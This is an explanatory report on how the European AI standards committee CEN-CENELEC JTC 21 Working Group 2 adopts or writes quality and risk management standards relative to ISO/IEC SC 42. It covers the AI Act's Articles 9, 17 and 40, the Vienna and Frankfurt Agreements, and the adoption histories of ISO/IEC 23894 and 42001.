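# How CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 2 adopts international AI standards from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

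## The two committees and the legal weight of a European standard

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing or managing something. Nobody has to follow one unless a law or contract requires it. Two committees matter most for artificial intelligence (AI) standards in Europe: the international ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which has an American secretariat, and the European CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which has a Danish one. JTC 21 adopts some of SC 42's texts word for word and writes other standards itself. Its Working Group 2, which is responsible for quality management and risk management, has done both. The choice matters because the European Union's AI Act gives certain European standards a legal effect that no international standard has.

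### Who sits in each committee

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one for each country. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has the same structure and covers electrical and electronic technology. Computing falls within the scope of both, so they run a joint committee, JTC 1, with subcommittees for different branches of computing. The AI subcommittee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). JTC 1 decided to create it at a meeting in Vladivostok, and it first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 42's work ranges from vocabulary and data quality to the testing of AI systems. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was preparing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal.

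The members of SC 42 are national bodies from around the world. Participating members send experts to the drafting groups and vote on the results, while observers can comment but cannot vote. The American body, ANSI, supplies the chair and the committee manager. In November 2024, the convenors of the five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

Europe's counterparts to ISO and IEC are the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), which covers most fields, and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), which covers the electrical ones. CEN's members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2*. They include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, which are outside the EU. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, in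 June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. The Danish standards body, DS, runs its secretariat.

CEN and CENELEC task JTC 21 with identifying and adopting international standards, including those of SC 42, and with producing its own standards for European needs. Under the scope statement in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the committee must "produce" documents that underpin "primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". It only has to "consider" adopting relevant international standards, so it can decide against adopting one.

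Working Group 2 of JTC 21 is titled "Operational aspects". Its official description adds little to that title, but its catalogue of five documents gives a clearer picture of its work. Two come unchanged from SC 42: EN ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, and EN ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. The group wrote two others for the AI Act, the quality management standard EN 18286 and the draft risk management standard prEN 18228. The fifth is a technical report on conformity assessment, which checks whether a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements.

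European countries take part in both SC 42 and JTC 21. Luxembourg's national AI commission, which has 28 delegates, has access to both, and experts from Britain, Italy, France and Switzerland have led joint groups that SC 42 runs with other committees. The European Commission encourages this by funding StandICT.eu. The programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts in information technology standards, partly so that they can take leading roles in the international organisations.

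The American and Chinese standards bodies, ANSI and SAC, vote in SC 42 but are not members of CEN or CENELEC, so they do not vote on what JTC 21 produces. They could vote on the wording of any SC 42 text that JTC 21 adopts unchanged, but only European bodies decide on a text that JTC 21 writes itself. In 2022 SC 42 formed a group to look for JTC 21 projects that the two committees could develop together under the Vienna Agreement, the cooperation agreement between ISO and CEN.

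### What a European Standard obliges its members to do

ISO and IEC do not require their members to adopt international standards. A national body can publish one unchanged, modify it, or keep a national standard that contradicts it.

Once CEN and CENELEC approve a text as a European Standard (EN), the CEN-CENELEC Internal Regulations oblige every member to give it the status of a national standard without alteration. Each member must also withdraw any conflicting national standard by the date given in the European Standard's foreword. The same text then appears with the prefix DIN EN in Germany, NF EN in France and BS EN in Britain.

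Adoption by JTC 21 therefore changes the status of an SC 42 text considerably, even if the wording stays the same. Before adoption, each of the 34 national bodies could decide what to do with the text. Afterwards, they must all publish it, and none can keep a conflicting national standard. This duty also applies outside the EU. Britain has left the EU but remains in CEN, and in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) its national body, BSI, presents to its customers a standard whose title refers to an EU law.

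All of this binds standards bodies. A company in any of the 34 countries can still ignore the standard.

### What the AI Act requires of providers

Companies' duties come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, those that can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples including software that sorts job applicants' CVs, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Most of the duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Two of the Act's articles deal with the subjects Working Group 2 works on.

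Article 9 requires a risk management system. The word "system" here means a process that the provider runs, documents and keeps updating for as long as the AI system exists. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider has to:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
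- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee;
- evaluate further risks that come to light from data gathered after the system is on the market;
- adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

The article also ranks the measures. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it should then add controls and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that will use the system. The provider must judge any remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but the article sets no figure for what is acceptable. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds that it has set beforehand. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely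 to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design and development or through adequate technical information.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions that ensure it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen things the system must include. Some concern engineering, such as procedures for design, testing and data handling. Others concern what happens after sale, such as monitoring the product, reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities. The provider must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. The risk management system of Article 9 is one of the thirteen items, so a provider cannot fully satisfy Article 17 while neglecting Article 9.

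How elaborate all this must be depends on the company's size. Under the 2026 amendment to the Act, proportionality matters particularly for providers that are small and medium-sized enterprises or "small mid-caps", the next size up. These providers must still maintain the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Both articles state aims but leave much of the method open, including what makes a remaining risk "acceptable" and how often tests should take place. Since 1985, EU product law has dealt with such gaps through what the European Ombudsman describes as the "New Approach", under which legislation contains only essential requirements and European standards supply the technical detail. These are called harmonised standards, which Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 defines as European Standards that one of the European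 standards bodies has adopted on the basis of a request from the Commission for the application of EU harmonisation law.

A harmonised standard begins with that request. For the AI Act, the Commission sent one to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The Commission recorded their acceptance when it renewed the request to match the final law. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, quality management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors during drafting. They do not write the text, but they can point out early where it departs from the law.

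After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission assesses whether it reflects the legal requirements, using Annex Z, an annex that maps the standard's clauses to the articles of the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union.

The legal effect comes only with that citation. Under Article 40(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a cited harmonised standard. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof in practice. Suppose an authority doubts that the maker of a CV-sorting program has managed the program's risks properly. If the maker has followed a cited standard on risk management, the authority has to show that the program falls short of Article 9. Without such a standard,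 the maker has to justify its own method. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

Providers may comply without applying the cited standard. Under Article 17, a company that does not apply the relevant harmonised standards in full must document the other means by which it will comply. But applying the cited standard is safer, and for many companies probably cheaper.

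The wording of the Act does not settle whether a cited standard on quality management brings a presumption of conformity, a question that directly affects Working Group 2. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) ties the presumption to "the requirements set out in Section 2" of the Act's third chapter. Article 9, on risk management, is in Section 2, but Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. Read literally, a cited standard on risk management would bring a presumption, while one on quality management might bring none, although the Commission requested both. The 2026 amendment left paragraph 1 unchanged but added a passage to paragraph 2 that tells the Commission to request standards for "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3 and with EU product laws. Whoever drafted that passage seems to have assumed that a presumption for Section 3 is possible.

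Under the third paragraph of Article 40, participants in standardisation should take existing international standards into account if these are consistent with EU values, fundamental rights and interests. The Commission also says it prefers international standards, but only where they fit the legal requirements.

### When the obligations apply

Articles 9 and 17 do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, with a further year for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved both dates:

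| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. The European Parliament and Council signed the amendment on 8 July 2026, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. A system on the market before the new date does not have to meet the requirements unless its design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

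Late standards were one reason for the delay, as the amendment's preamble states. CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, had found that committee members struggled to agree even on which new projects to start and what these should cover. The new dates are fixed in law and do not depend on whether the standards are ready. Article 40 has applied since 2 August 2026, so the Commission can already cite a standard for requirements that providers do not yet have to meet.

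A text can therefore be a European Standard without being a harmonised one. All 34 countries must publish EN ISO/IEC 42001, for example, but a provider that follows it gains no presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the Act. The Commission requested a different standard for quality management under the Act, and EN 18286 was written to meet that request. The Parliament's briefing calls EN 18286 harmonised for that reason, but the standard would still have to be cited in the Official Journal to give a presumption of conformity.

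## How an international AI standard becomes a European one

EN ISO/IEC 23894 and EN ISO/IEC 42001 became European Standards under cooperation rules that are much older than either AI committee. Under these rules, either a European committee adopts a text that the international side has already published, or the two sides develop one text together and vote on it at the same time. New SC 42 standards take the first route because CEN and CENELEC have exempted SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, from the second.

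### The Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements

ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 to avoid writing separate standards on the same subject. In April 2026 they merged two older sets of instructions into new guidelines, which their staff explained that July in *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026). Members of both organisations commit to working primarily at ISO level, and the highest goal is for ISO and CEN to publish identical standards. The agreement also allows for CEN's own needs, above all harmonised standards for EU law, and either organisation may go ahead separately if cooperation does not produce the expected result.

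The agreement also allows looser cooperation than sharing a text. Committees can exchange documents and send up to four observers to each other's meetings. CEN also accepts comments on its draft European Standards from ISO members outside CEN, so a body like ANSI can comment on a European draft but not vote on it.

The IEC and CENELEC's counterpart to the Vienna Agreement is the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which replaced earlier versions from 1991 and 1996. Under the Vienna Agreement, ISO and CEN develop a text in parallel only when each has opened a project for it. The main difference under the Frankfurt Agreement is that parallel voting is the rule and the committees need no special arrangement, as KAN's *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations* explains. When the IEC puts a draft standard to a vote, the draft also goes automatically to CENELEC's members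 unless CENELEC's Technical Board has made an exception, according to the agreement's text, CENELEC's *IEC - CENELEC Agreement on Common planning of new work and parallel voting* (2016).

CENELEC also offers its own new projects to the IEC first, unless its Technical Board finds that this would not suit European needs. If the IEC accepts a project and then falls behind the agreed plan, CENELEC can finish the work in Europe.

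SC 42 and JTC 21 are both joint committees, so both agreements matter for AI standards.

### Adopting a published text

Clause 4 of the Vienna guidelines deals with texts that one organisation has already published. The adopting organisation follows its own procedure. When CEN adopts an ISO standard, only CEN's members vote, since ISO's members have already approved the text. CEN and ISO describe these steps:

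1. The secretary of the CEN committee proposes a new project, and the committee votes on it. CEN normally wants at least five members to commit to taking part in a new project, but it waives this rule for an ISO text that it will not modify. If no CEN committee covers the subject, the Technical Board decides.
2. The text goes to enquiry, where the national members comment and vote. CEN cannot skip this vote, even though ISO published the text after votes of its own.
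3. If the enquiry result is positive, CEN skips the final vote and approves the text as a European Standard.

National members can comment during the enquiry, but an identical adoption cannot include any changes they request to the text. A member that finds a serious fault can vote against adoption or press for a revision.

CEN can change the text during adoption, but this is discouraged. The secretaries of the two committees should first consult each other and inform their head offices. They are advised to revise the standard jointly, so that ISO and CEN again have the same text. CEN may adopt a modified version only if that is impossible. The modified version must explain its changes and carry a different reference number, so a company that follows the ISO edition can see that the European one differs.

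### Developing one text together

Parallel development, covered in clause 5, starts earlier. Each organisation opens a project, and the two agree on which will lead. The leading committee drafts the text under its own organisation's rules. The other committee receives early drafts and may comment on them and send representatives.

The finished draft then goes to a joint enquiry. ISO votes on it as a Draft International Standard while CEN holds its enquiry on the same text. Translation into French and German takes six to eight weeks and voting takes 12. The ballots are separate, so a national body that belongs to both organisations votes twice. The leading committee deals with the comments from both sides, and the two committees then agree whether to go straight to publication or hold a final vote. The final vote also consists of two simultaneous ballots and lasts eight weeks. If both results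 are positive, ISO's central office prepares the final text and both organisations publish it.

ISO leads by default. CEN can lead only if it gives a justification and a simple majority of the ISO committee's participating members from outside CEN agree. European countries therefore cannot use their numbers in an ISO committee to give CEN the lead. If this rule applied to an SC 42 project, countries such as the United States, China, Japan and Canada would decide whether JTC 21 could lead it. Disputes go to ISO's Technical Management Board and CEN's Technical Board.

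Under the 2026 guidelines, a standardisation request from the Commission also does not by itself justify transferring the lead. The previous edition, ISO and CEN's *Guidelines for the implementation of the Agreement on Technical Cooperation* (2016), gave such requests as an example of a legitimate reason for an exception. A CEN committee with a deadline from the Commission now has a weaker case for taking over a joint project, although it can still propose a purely European one.

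### How the votes are counted, and what happens when they differ

In ISO each country has one vote. A Draft International Standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

Under the CEN-CENELEC Internal Regulations, a European Standard needs votes in favour from at least 55% of the members voting, and those members' countries must have at least 65% of the combined population of all the countries voting. Abstentions do not count. A few populous countries can therefore defeat a text that most members support.

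The two ballots on one text can thus have different results, partly because of the counting rules. CENELEC gives another reason in a note to the Frankfurt Agreement, which is that an IEC standard has the status of a recommendation, while a European Standard binds the members. A national body might well support a text as an international recommendation but vote against it as a European Standard that it would have to apply.

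Under the Frankfurt Agreement, if the IEC approves a text and CENELEC does not, the IEC publishes it anyway. According to CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)*, the responsible European committee can then propose to the Technical Board that CENELEC either exempt the standard from the parallel procedure, in which case no European edition appears, or draft "common modifications", which are European changes to the international text. CENELEC offers these changes to the IEC for a later edition.

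If the IEC rejects the text, CENELEC's Technical Board can approve the draft as a European Standard if the European vote was positive, start separate European work, or make a new proposal to the IEC. The Vienna Agreement leaves more to negotiation. After each joint ballot, the ISO and CEN committees discuss the result and try to agree on the next step. If they can't agree, they can proceed separately.

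### The exemption that covers SC 42

CEN and CENELEC exempted JTC 1's standards from the parallel procedures in 2017. The exemption covers all of JTC 1's subcommittees, including SC 42, which did not exist at the time. In an October 2023 webinar on the Frankfurt Agreement, Thonet, Missiroli and colleagues (2023) described JTC 1's work as "permanently exempted from parallel development", but added that CEN and CENELEC could still adopt its standards.

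An SC 42 standard therefore becomes a European one only if somebody in Europe proposes its adoption. European experts influence SC 42's drafts through their national delegations, but JTC 21 does not hold a simultaneous vote on them. The exemption also means that nobody routinely checks an SC 42 draft against EU law while its wording can still change. If the published text falls short of the AI Act, a European standard that adopts it unchanged will fall short too.

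The exemption may not rule out every joint project. The Frankfurt Agreement allows CENELEC to consider a specific draft for parallel voting even when the committee's work is generally outside CENELEC's requirements. SC 42 formed its group to look for suitable projects in 2022, so it evidently thought then that joint work was possible.

Two decisions of the Technical Boards, in effect since 1 February 2024, have made adoption simpler. Decision BT 027/2023 allows joint committees such as JTC 21 to approve adoptions of JTC 1 standards, including those from SC 42, after an eight-week consultation. They no longer need a separate decision from the Technical Boards.

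Under Decision BT 026/2023, when JTC 1 begins to revise a standard that Europe has already adopted, a parallel European revision starts automatically. The exemption therefore matters most for a first edition. If SC 42 revises ISO/IEC 42001, JTC 21's members should be able to comment and vote while the text can still change, which they could not do as a European committee for the first edition. The parallel revision also keeps the European edition from falling years behind the international one.

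### When a draft does not satisfy EU law

A joint draft meant to become a harmonised standard must also pass a check by HAS ("harmonised standards") consultants, independent experts whom the Commission employs through Ernst & Young. They compare the draft with the law and the Commission's request. Annex Z ("Annex ZZ" at CENELEC), where the European committee maps clauses to legal requirements, is central to their work.

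The consultants can assess a draft at committee stage, at the enquiry and before the final vote, but they have no veto. Thonet and colleagues point out that an international committee decides for itself whether to act on the consultants' comments. A negative assessment at the enquiry does not affect the ballot, but it prevents ISO and CEN from skipping the final vote.

Suppose an ISO committee leads the drafting of a standard on industrial machine safety, and CEN wants the standard to support an EU safety law. The law requires manufacturers to fit a physical guard wherever possible. One clause of the draft lets them choose between a guard and a warning label, but Annex Z lists that clause as meeting the requirement. Just before the final vote, the consultant reports a "lack of compliance".

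The report suspends the vote for up to 12 weeks. Within seven weeks of receiving it, the leaders of the two committees and the project leader have to agree on what to do. CEN and ISO list six options:

1. The committees rewrite the clause and ask for another assessment before the vote. This is the recommended option.
2. They hold the vote first and get the new assessment during or after it. This is exceptional, and risky for the timetable, because any revision of the draft then requires a second vote.
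3. They go ahead without a new assessment. This is also exceptional, and suits cases where the consultant's report is short and the problem simple.
4. They remove the links with EU law. The CEN committee has to decide this. The standard can still become an EN ISO standard, but it no longer serves as a harmonised one.
5. They abandon the project in both organisations. Both committees have to agree, and CEN's Technical Board then decides as well.
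6. They take the project out of the Vienna Agreement, so that ISO and CEN can continue separately. This usually needs decisions from both committees.

In this example, the first option means deleting the words that allow a label. The ISO committee has to agree to this because ISO and CEN share the clause. The deletion would also change the standard for manufacturers in Brazil and Japan, where the EU law does not apply and the national bodies may be content with labels. If the ISO committee refuses, CEN can drop the link with the law or try to leave the joint project, but it cannot alter the clause on its own and still call the two texts identical.

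The CEN committee is responsible for Annex Z. The draft includes the annex during the joint votes, but ISO removes it before publishing its own edition, so it appears only in the European one. If the clause were sound but Annex Z cited the wrong article of the law, correcting the annex would not change the ISO edition that a reader in Brazil would use.

However, an annex can only describe what the clauses already do. Adding one to a published SC 42 standard would show which parts of the AI Act the standard covers and where it has gaps. Filling those gaps would require changing the text, so either SC 42 would have to agree to the changes or the European text would have to differ from the international one.

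### How often Europe adopts, modifies or writes its own

CEN very rarely publishes a modified ISO text. According to figures that CEN and ISO presented in July 2026, 65% of CEN's portfolio is purely European and 35% consists of EN ISO standards. Modified ISO standards make up 0.17%, or roughly one for every 200 adopted unchanged. A CEN committee that cannot accept an ISO text unchanged seems far more likely to seek a joint revision or write its own standard than to publish a modified version.

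Adopting a finished text is also less common than the two AI standards might suggest:

| Year | All CEN publications | Home-grown | Under the Vienna Agreement | ISO adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 993 | 569 | 424 | 84 |
| 2024 | 1,073 | 628 | 445 | 80 |
| 2025 | 1,135 | 659 | 476 | 62 |

In 2025, adoptions made up only 13% of the publications under the Vienna Agreement. The rest presumably came from parallel development, which a new SC 42 standard normally cannot use. ISO seldom adopts texts from CEN, and it adopted nine that year.

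The European share is higher among harmonised standards. At the end of March 2026, 71.5% of the harmonised standards that CEN had offered for citation in the Official Journal had no relation to an ISO text. At CENELEC, by contrast, about 75% of harmonised standards were identical to IEC standards or based on them, according to Thonet and colleagues in 2023. A standard for the AI Act that is not based on an international one is therefore ordinary for CEN but unusual for CENELEC.

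## The adoption of ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 adopted both of Working Group 2's international standards only after ISO and IEC had published them. ISO/IEC 23894 became a European Standard about a year after its international publication. ISO/IEC 42001 took 27 months, and for part of that time JTC 21 was unsure whether it still needed the standard.

### ISO/IEC 23894: advice on managing AI risk

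ISO/IEC 23894 gives organisations guidance on managing the risks of AI that they develop, supply or use. It applies ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, to AI and follows the same clause structure. Clause 4 covers principles, clause 5 covers the place of risk management in running the organisation, and clause 6 covers the process of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. Many subclauses in the European edition, CEN's *Information technology* (2024), consist of one sentence stating that the guidance in ISO 31000 applies, so a company needs both documents.

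ISO/IEC 23894 adds guidance to five of the eight principles in ISO 31000, covering features of AI that a general guide would miss. For example, some AI systems keep learning while in use, so their risks can change after the first assessment. Developers should keep track of how customers use their systems, although contracts and intellectual property can limit what they find out. Organisations should also watch how AI interacts with existing social patterns in ways that affect fairness, privacy or employment.

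ISO/IEC 23894 recommends that an organisation keep a documented inventory of where it develops or uses AI. Its three annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, and show how risk management fits the stages of an AI system's life cycle.

ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance. ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and ISO/IEC 23894 relies on "should". A company that keeps no inventory has not followed a recommendation, but it has not failed a requirement, so an auditor has no requirements to certify it against.

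### ISO/IEC 42001: requirements for a management system

ISO/IEC 42001 sets management system requirements for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) defines a management system as the connected elements an organisation uses to establish policies, objectives and the processes to achieve them. The standard's clauses have the same numbers and titles as those of other ISO management standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality, so a company can extend a system it already has.

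The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clause 4 (context): the company determines its role, the purpose of its AI systems, who has an interest in them and what those parties require. It then documents which activities the management system covers.
- Clause 5 (leadership): top management sets an AI policy, provides resources and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6 (planning): the company sets criteria for acceptable risk, plans how to assess and treat risks, and plans how to assess each system's impact on people and society. It also sets objectives.
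- Clause 7 (support): the company provides competent staff, communication and controlled documents.
- Clause 8 (operation): the company carries out the assessments and treatments it planned.
- Clause 9 (performance evaluation): the company measures results and runs internal audits, and top management reviews the system.
- Clause 10 (improvement): the company corrects failures to meet the requirements and keeps improving the system.

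Some of these duties recur. The law firm DLA Piper explains in *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024) that a company must repeat its risk and impact assessments when an AI system changes significantly. When the company finds a failure, it must also remove the cause so the failure does not happen again.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. One control concerns the AI policy, and another the allocation of roles. Annex B explains how to put the controls into practice and takes up about half of the document. A company does not have to use every control. It compares the list with its own risks and writes a "statement of applicability" explaining why it included or left out each one. It can also add its own controls. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different safeguards.

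### Risk as the "effect of uncertainty"

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", with a note that the effect can be positive or negative. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applicants' CVs might expect it to halve the time recruiters spend on each vacancy. Under this definition, the possibility that the software will save even more time is a risk, and so is the possibility that it will wrongly reject older applicants.

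Under the AI Act, only the second possibility is a risk. In late 2024, the Commission was preparing to add the Act's definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity, to its standardisation request. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2024), which a JTC 21 task group reviews, lists the definition of risk among the difficulties that had come up during drafting.

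Even with the wider definition, ISO/IEC 42001 addresses harm to people, since its impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and societies. But the company decides which risks are acceptable, and it can weigh them against its own objectives. A note in ISO/IEC 23894 warns that the different meanings of "risk" in international standards often cause confusion.

### The dates of the two adoptions

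| Step | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| International publication | February 2023 | 18 December 2023 |
| German project entry | 7 July 2023 | 10 February 2025 |
| Draft available for comment | November 2023 | November 2025 |
| Approval by CEN | 12 February 2024 | 13 March 2026 |
| European publication | 21 February 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Deadline for national adoption | August 2024 | September 2026 |
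| Time from international to European publication | about 12 months | 27 months |

The German dates come from the project register of DIN, the German standards body, where the entry for ISO/IEC 23894 is titled *Information technology*. They show when work began in one member country, which may differ from when JTC 21 started. If they are a fair guide, about nine of the 15 extra months for ISO/IEC 42001 passed before the project began.

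JTC 21 normally took a year to adopt an international standard, but ISO/IEC 42001 was an exception. According to ETUC, the committee had adopted five full international standards by May 2025, including ISO/IEC 23894. The European edition of each is dated the year after the international one.

Both European editions consist of a CEN cover page, a short European foreword and the complete international text. The forewords state that ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, prepared the text and that JTC 21 took it over. In the endorsement notices, CEN and CENELEC approve ISO/IEC 23894:2023 and ISO/IEC 42001:2023 "without any modification". Neither edition has an Annex Z, and the table of contents for the European part of each lists only the foreword. Without an Annex Z, the Commission could not cite either standard in the Official Journal.

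### Why ISO/IEC 42001 took 27 months

Neither JTC 21 nor CEN has published a reason for the delay, but the committee's records suggest one. ETUC reported that in February 2024, two months after the international publication, JTC 21 planned to submit ISO/IEC 42001 for European adoption. That June, according to ETUC's July 2024 issue, the committee launched a separate project for a quality management standard written for the AI Act. That standard became EN 18286.

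The new project seems to have made the adoption less urgent. ISO/IEC 42001 was still a "preliminary" item in JTC 21's internal list of projects dated 31 August 2024, which JTC 21 published and ETUC attached to its newsletter. Members had approved a proposal to start work, with Belgium voting against for reasons not given in the entry, but the entry is also marked "Tbd if adoption is still needed" and "Will not be harmonised by the EC". In November 2024, JTC 21 decided to prioritise the standards in the Commission's request over other projects, which would have pushed ISO/IEC 42001 further back.

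The adoption resumed in May 2025, when JTC 21 agreed to hold a ballot on it. ETUC reported in September that the ballot had received 21 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions, so Belgium had either dropped its opposition or not voted.

On 30 September 2025, the Technical Boards stopped registering new proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's November 2025 issue. The pause was to last until the enquiries on the requested standards were over. ISO/IEC 42001 had already passed its ballot, but it might have had to wait if it had been proposed a few months later.

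The remaining steps were quick. The enquiry ran for 12 weeks, from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026. CEN approved the standard 29 days after the enquiry closed, which left no time for an eight-week final vote. The standard came out 22 months before 11 January 2028, the publication date listed in CEN's catalogue entry for the draft during the enquiry.

The German register contains three entries for the adoption, all from 2025:

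- DIN dates the first to 10 February. It has the European work item number JT021048 and covers the German edition, DIN EN ISO/IEC 42001.
- The second, which DIN dates to 4 September, has the same work item number but covers the European draft, prEN ISO/IEC 42001.
- The third dates from 19 November, the day before the enquiry opened. DIN gives it the document number "DIN EN ISO/IEC 42001_alt" and no work item number.

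DIN does not explain why there are three entries. The first two may separate the German edition from the European draft. The "Alt" in the third could be the German word for "old", which would suggest a superseded record, or it could stand for "alternative". It is also unclear why the first entry predates JTC 21's decision to hold a ballot by three months. JTC 21's August 2024 list used a different work item number, JT021011, so the committee evidently replaced the original project.

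### What adoption means for a company with a certificate

Suppose the maker of the CV-sorting software obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025. The European edition adds no requirements for the company to meet. *Information technology* (2026), the catalogue entry from the Dutch standards body NEN, lists it as identical to the international text. A certification body might want to add the European number when it renews the certificate, but the change of number gives it no technical reason to demand a new audit.

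Adoption changed the standard's position in the market because all 34 member countries had to publish it. CEN's catalogue lists British, Dutch, Irish, Swedish and Spanish editions, and DIN published the German one in August 2026. If a customer in any of these countries asks for the national standard on AI management, a company that follows the international standard is already following it. The company also faces less risk that one of these countries will introduce a competing standard.

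The certificate does not change the company's position under the AI Act, and the company still has no presumption of conformity. The certificate covers the management system within boundaries the company chose, which may include only one part of the business. It does not certify that the CV-sorting software meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The certificate can still be useful evidence. The company has to document how it meets Article 17, and this documentation can include its policies, audits and assigned responsibilities. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements, as ETUC's December 2025 issue points out, so the company has to meet the rest in another way.

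### The expectation that ISO/IEC 42001 would be harmonised

Many companies may have hoped that ISO/IEC 42001 would give them a presumption of conformity. On 11 January 2024, less than a month after the standard was published, DLA Piper told its clients that CEN and CENELEC were expected to adopt it and that it would "therefore gain the status of a harmonised European standard". Companies responsible for high-risk AI would then benefit from the presumption.

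The adoption that DLA Piper predicted happened two years later, but the firm was wrong to infer that the standard would therefore be harmonised, since adoption alone is not enough. Elsewhere in the article, it did mention publication in the Official Journal as a condition. The expectation was reasonable at the time, because the Act was not yet final and JTC 21 had not started its own quality management standard.

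By the end of August 2024, JTC 21 had ruled out harmonisation in its project list. A company that sought certification in early 2024 mainly to gain the presumption of conformity would have had to change its plans within eight months.

### Whether SC 42 is revising the two standards

There is no sign that SC 42 has begun to revise ISO/IEC 23894 or ISO/IEC 42001, though the evidence is more than a year old. ETUC's account of SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney lists no revision of either one, but it covers only projects of interest to civil society.

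SC 42 was instead preparing a handbook for small companies, guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001, and guidance on the risks of generative AI. In 2025 it also published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. That standard affects certificate holders indirectly, through their auditors.

SC 42 was also amending its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, to cover generative AI. Both adopted standards take their basic terms from the 2022 edition and cite it by year. Under ISO's rules, a dated reference covers only the edition cited, so the new terms will not automatically become part of either standard. SC 42 would have to update the references, and the European editions would then need the same change to remain identical to the international ones.

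## The quality and risk standards that Working Group 2 wrote itself

Working Group 2 wrote EN 18286 and prEN 18228 because the Commission wanted standards that follow the AI Act closely, and SC 42's texts do not. The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to cover Article 17 and rejected it. ISO/IEC 23894 had a more basic problem, since it is only guidance.

### The conditions in the standardisation request

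The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the request of May 2023. CEN and CENELEC may base a harmonised standard on an ISO or IEC text only if they can ensure that it is compatible with the Act's "purpose and approach", which includes consistency with its definitions, objectives and obligations.

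An annex adds detailed conditions, and SC 42's two texts would struggle with at least four of them:

- The risk management standard must use the Act's definition of risk, which covers only harm. SC 42's definition also includes good outcomes.
- The standards must cover every element of Articles 9 and 17.
- Where applicable, they must contain criteria that an outsider can verify objectively. The guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 gives an authority little to verify.
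- A clause that only refers to another standard cannot claim to cover a legal requirement. Many subclauses of ISO/IEC 23894 only refer to ISO 31000.

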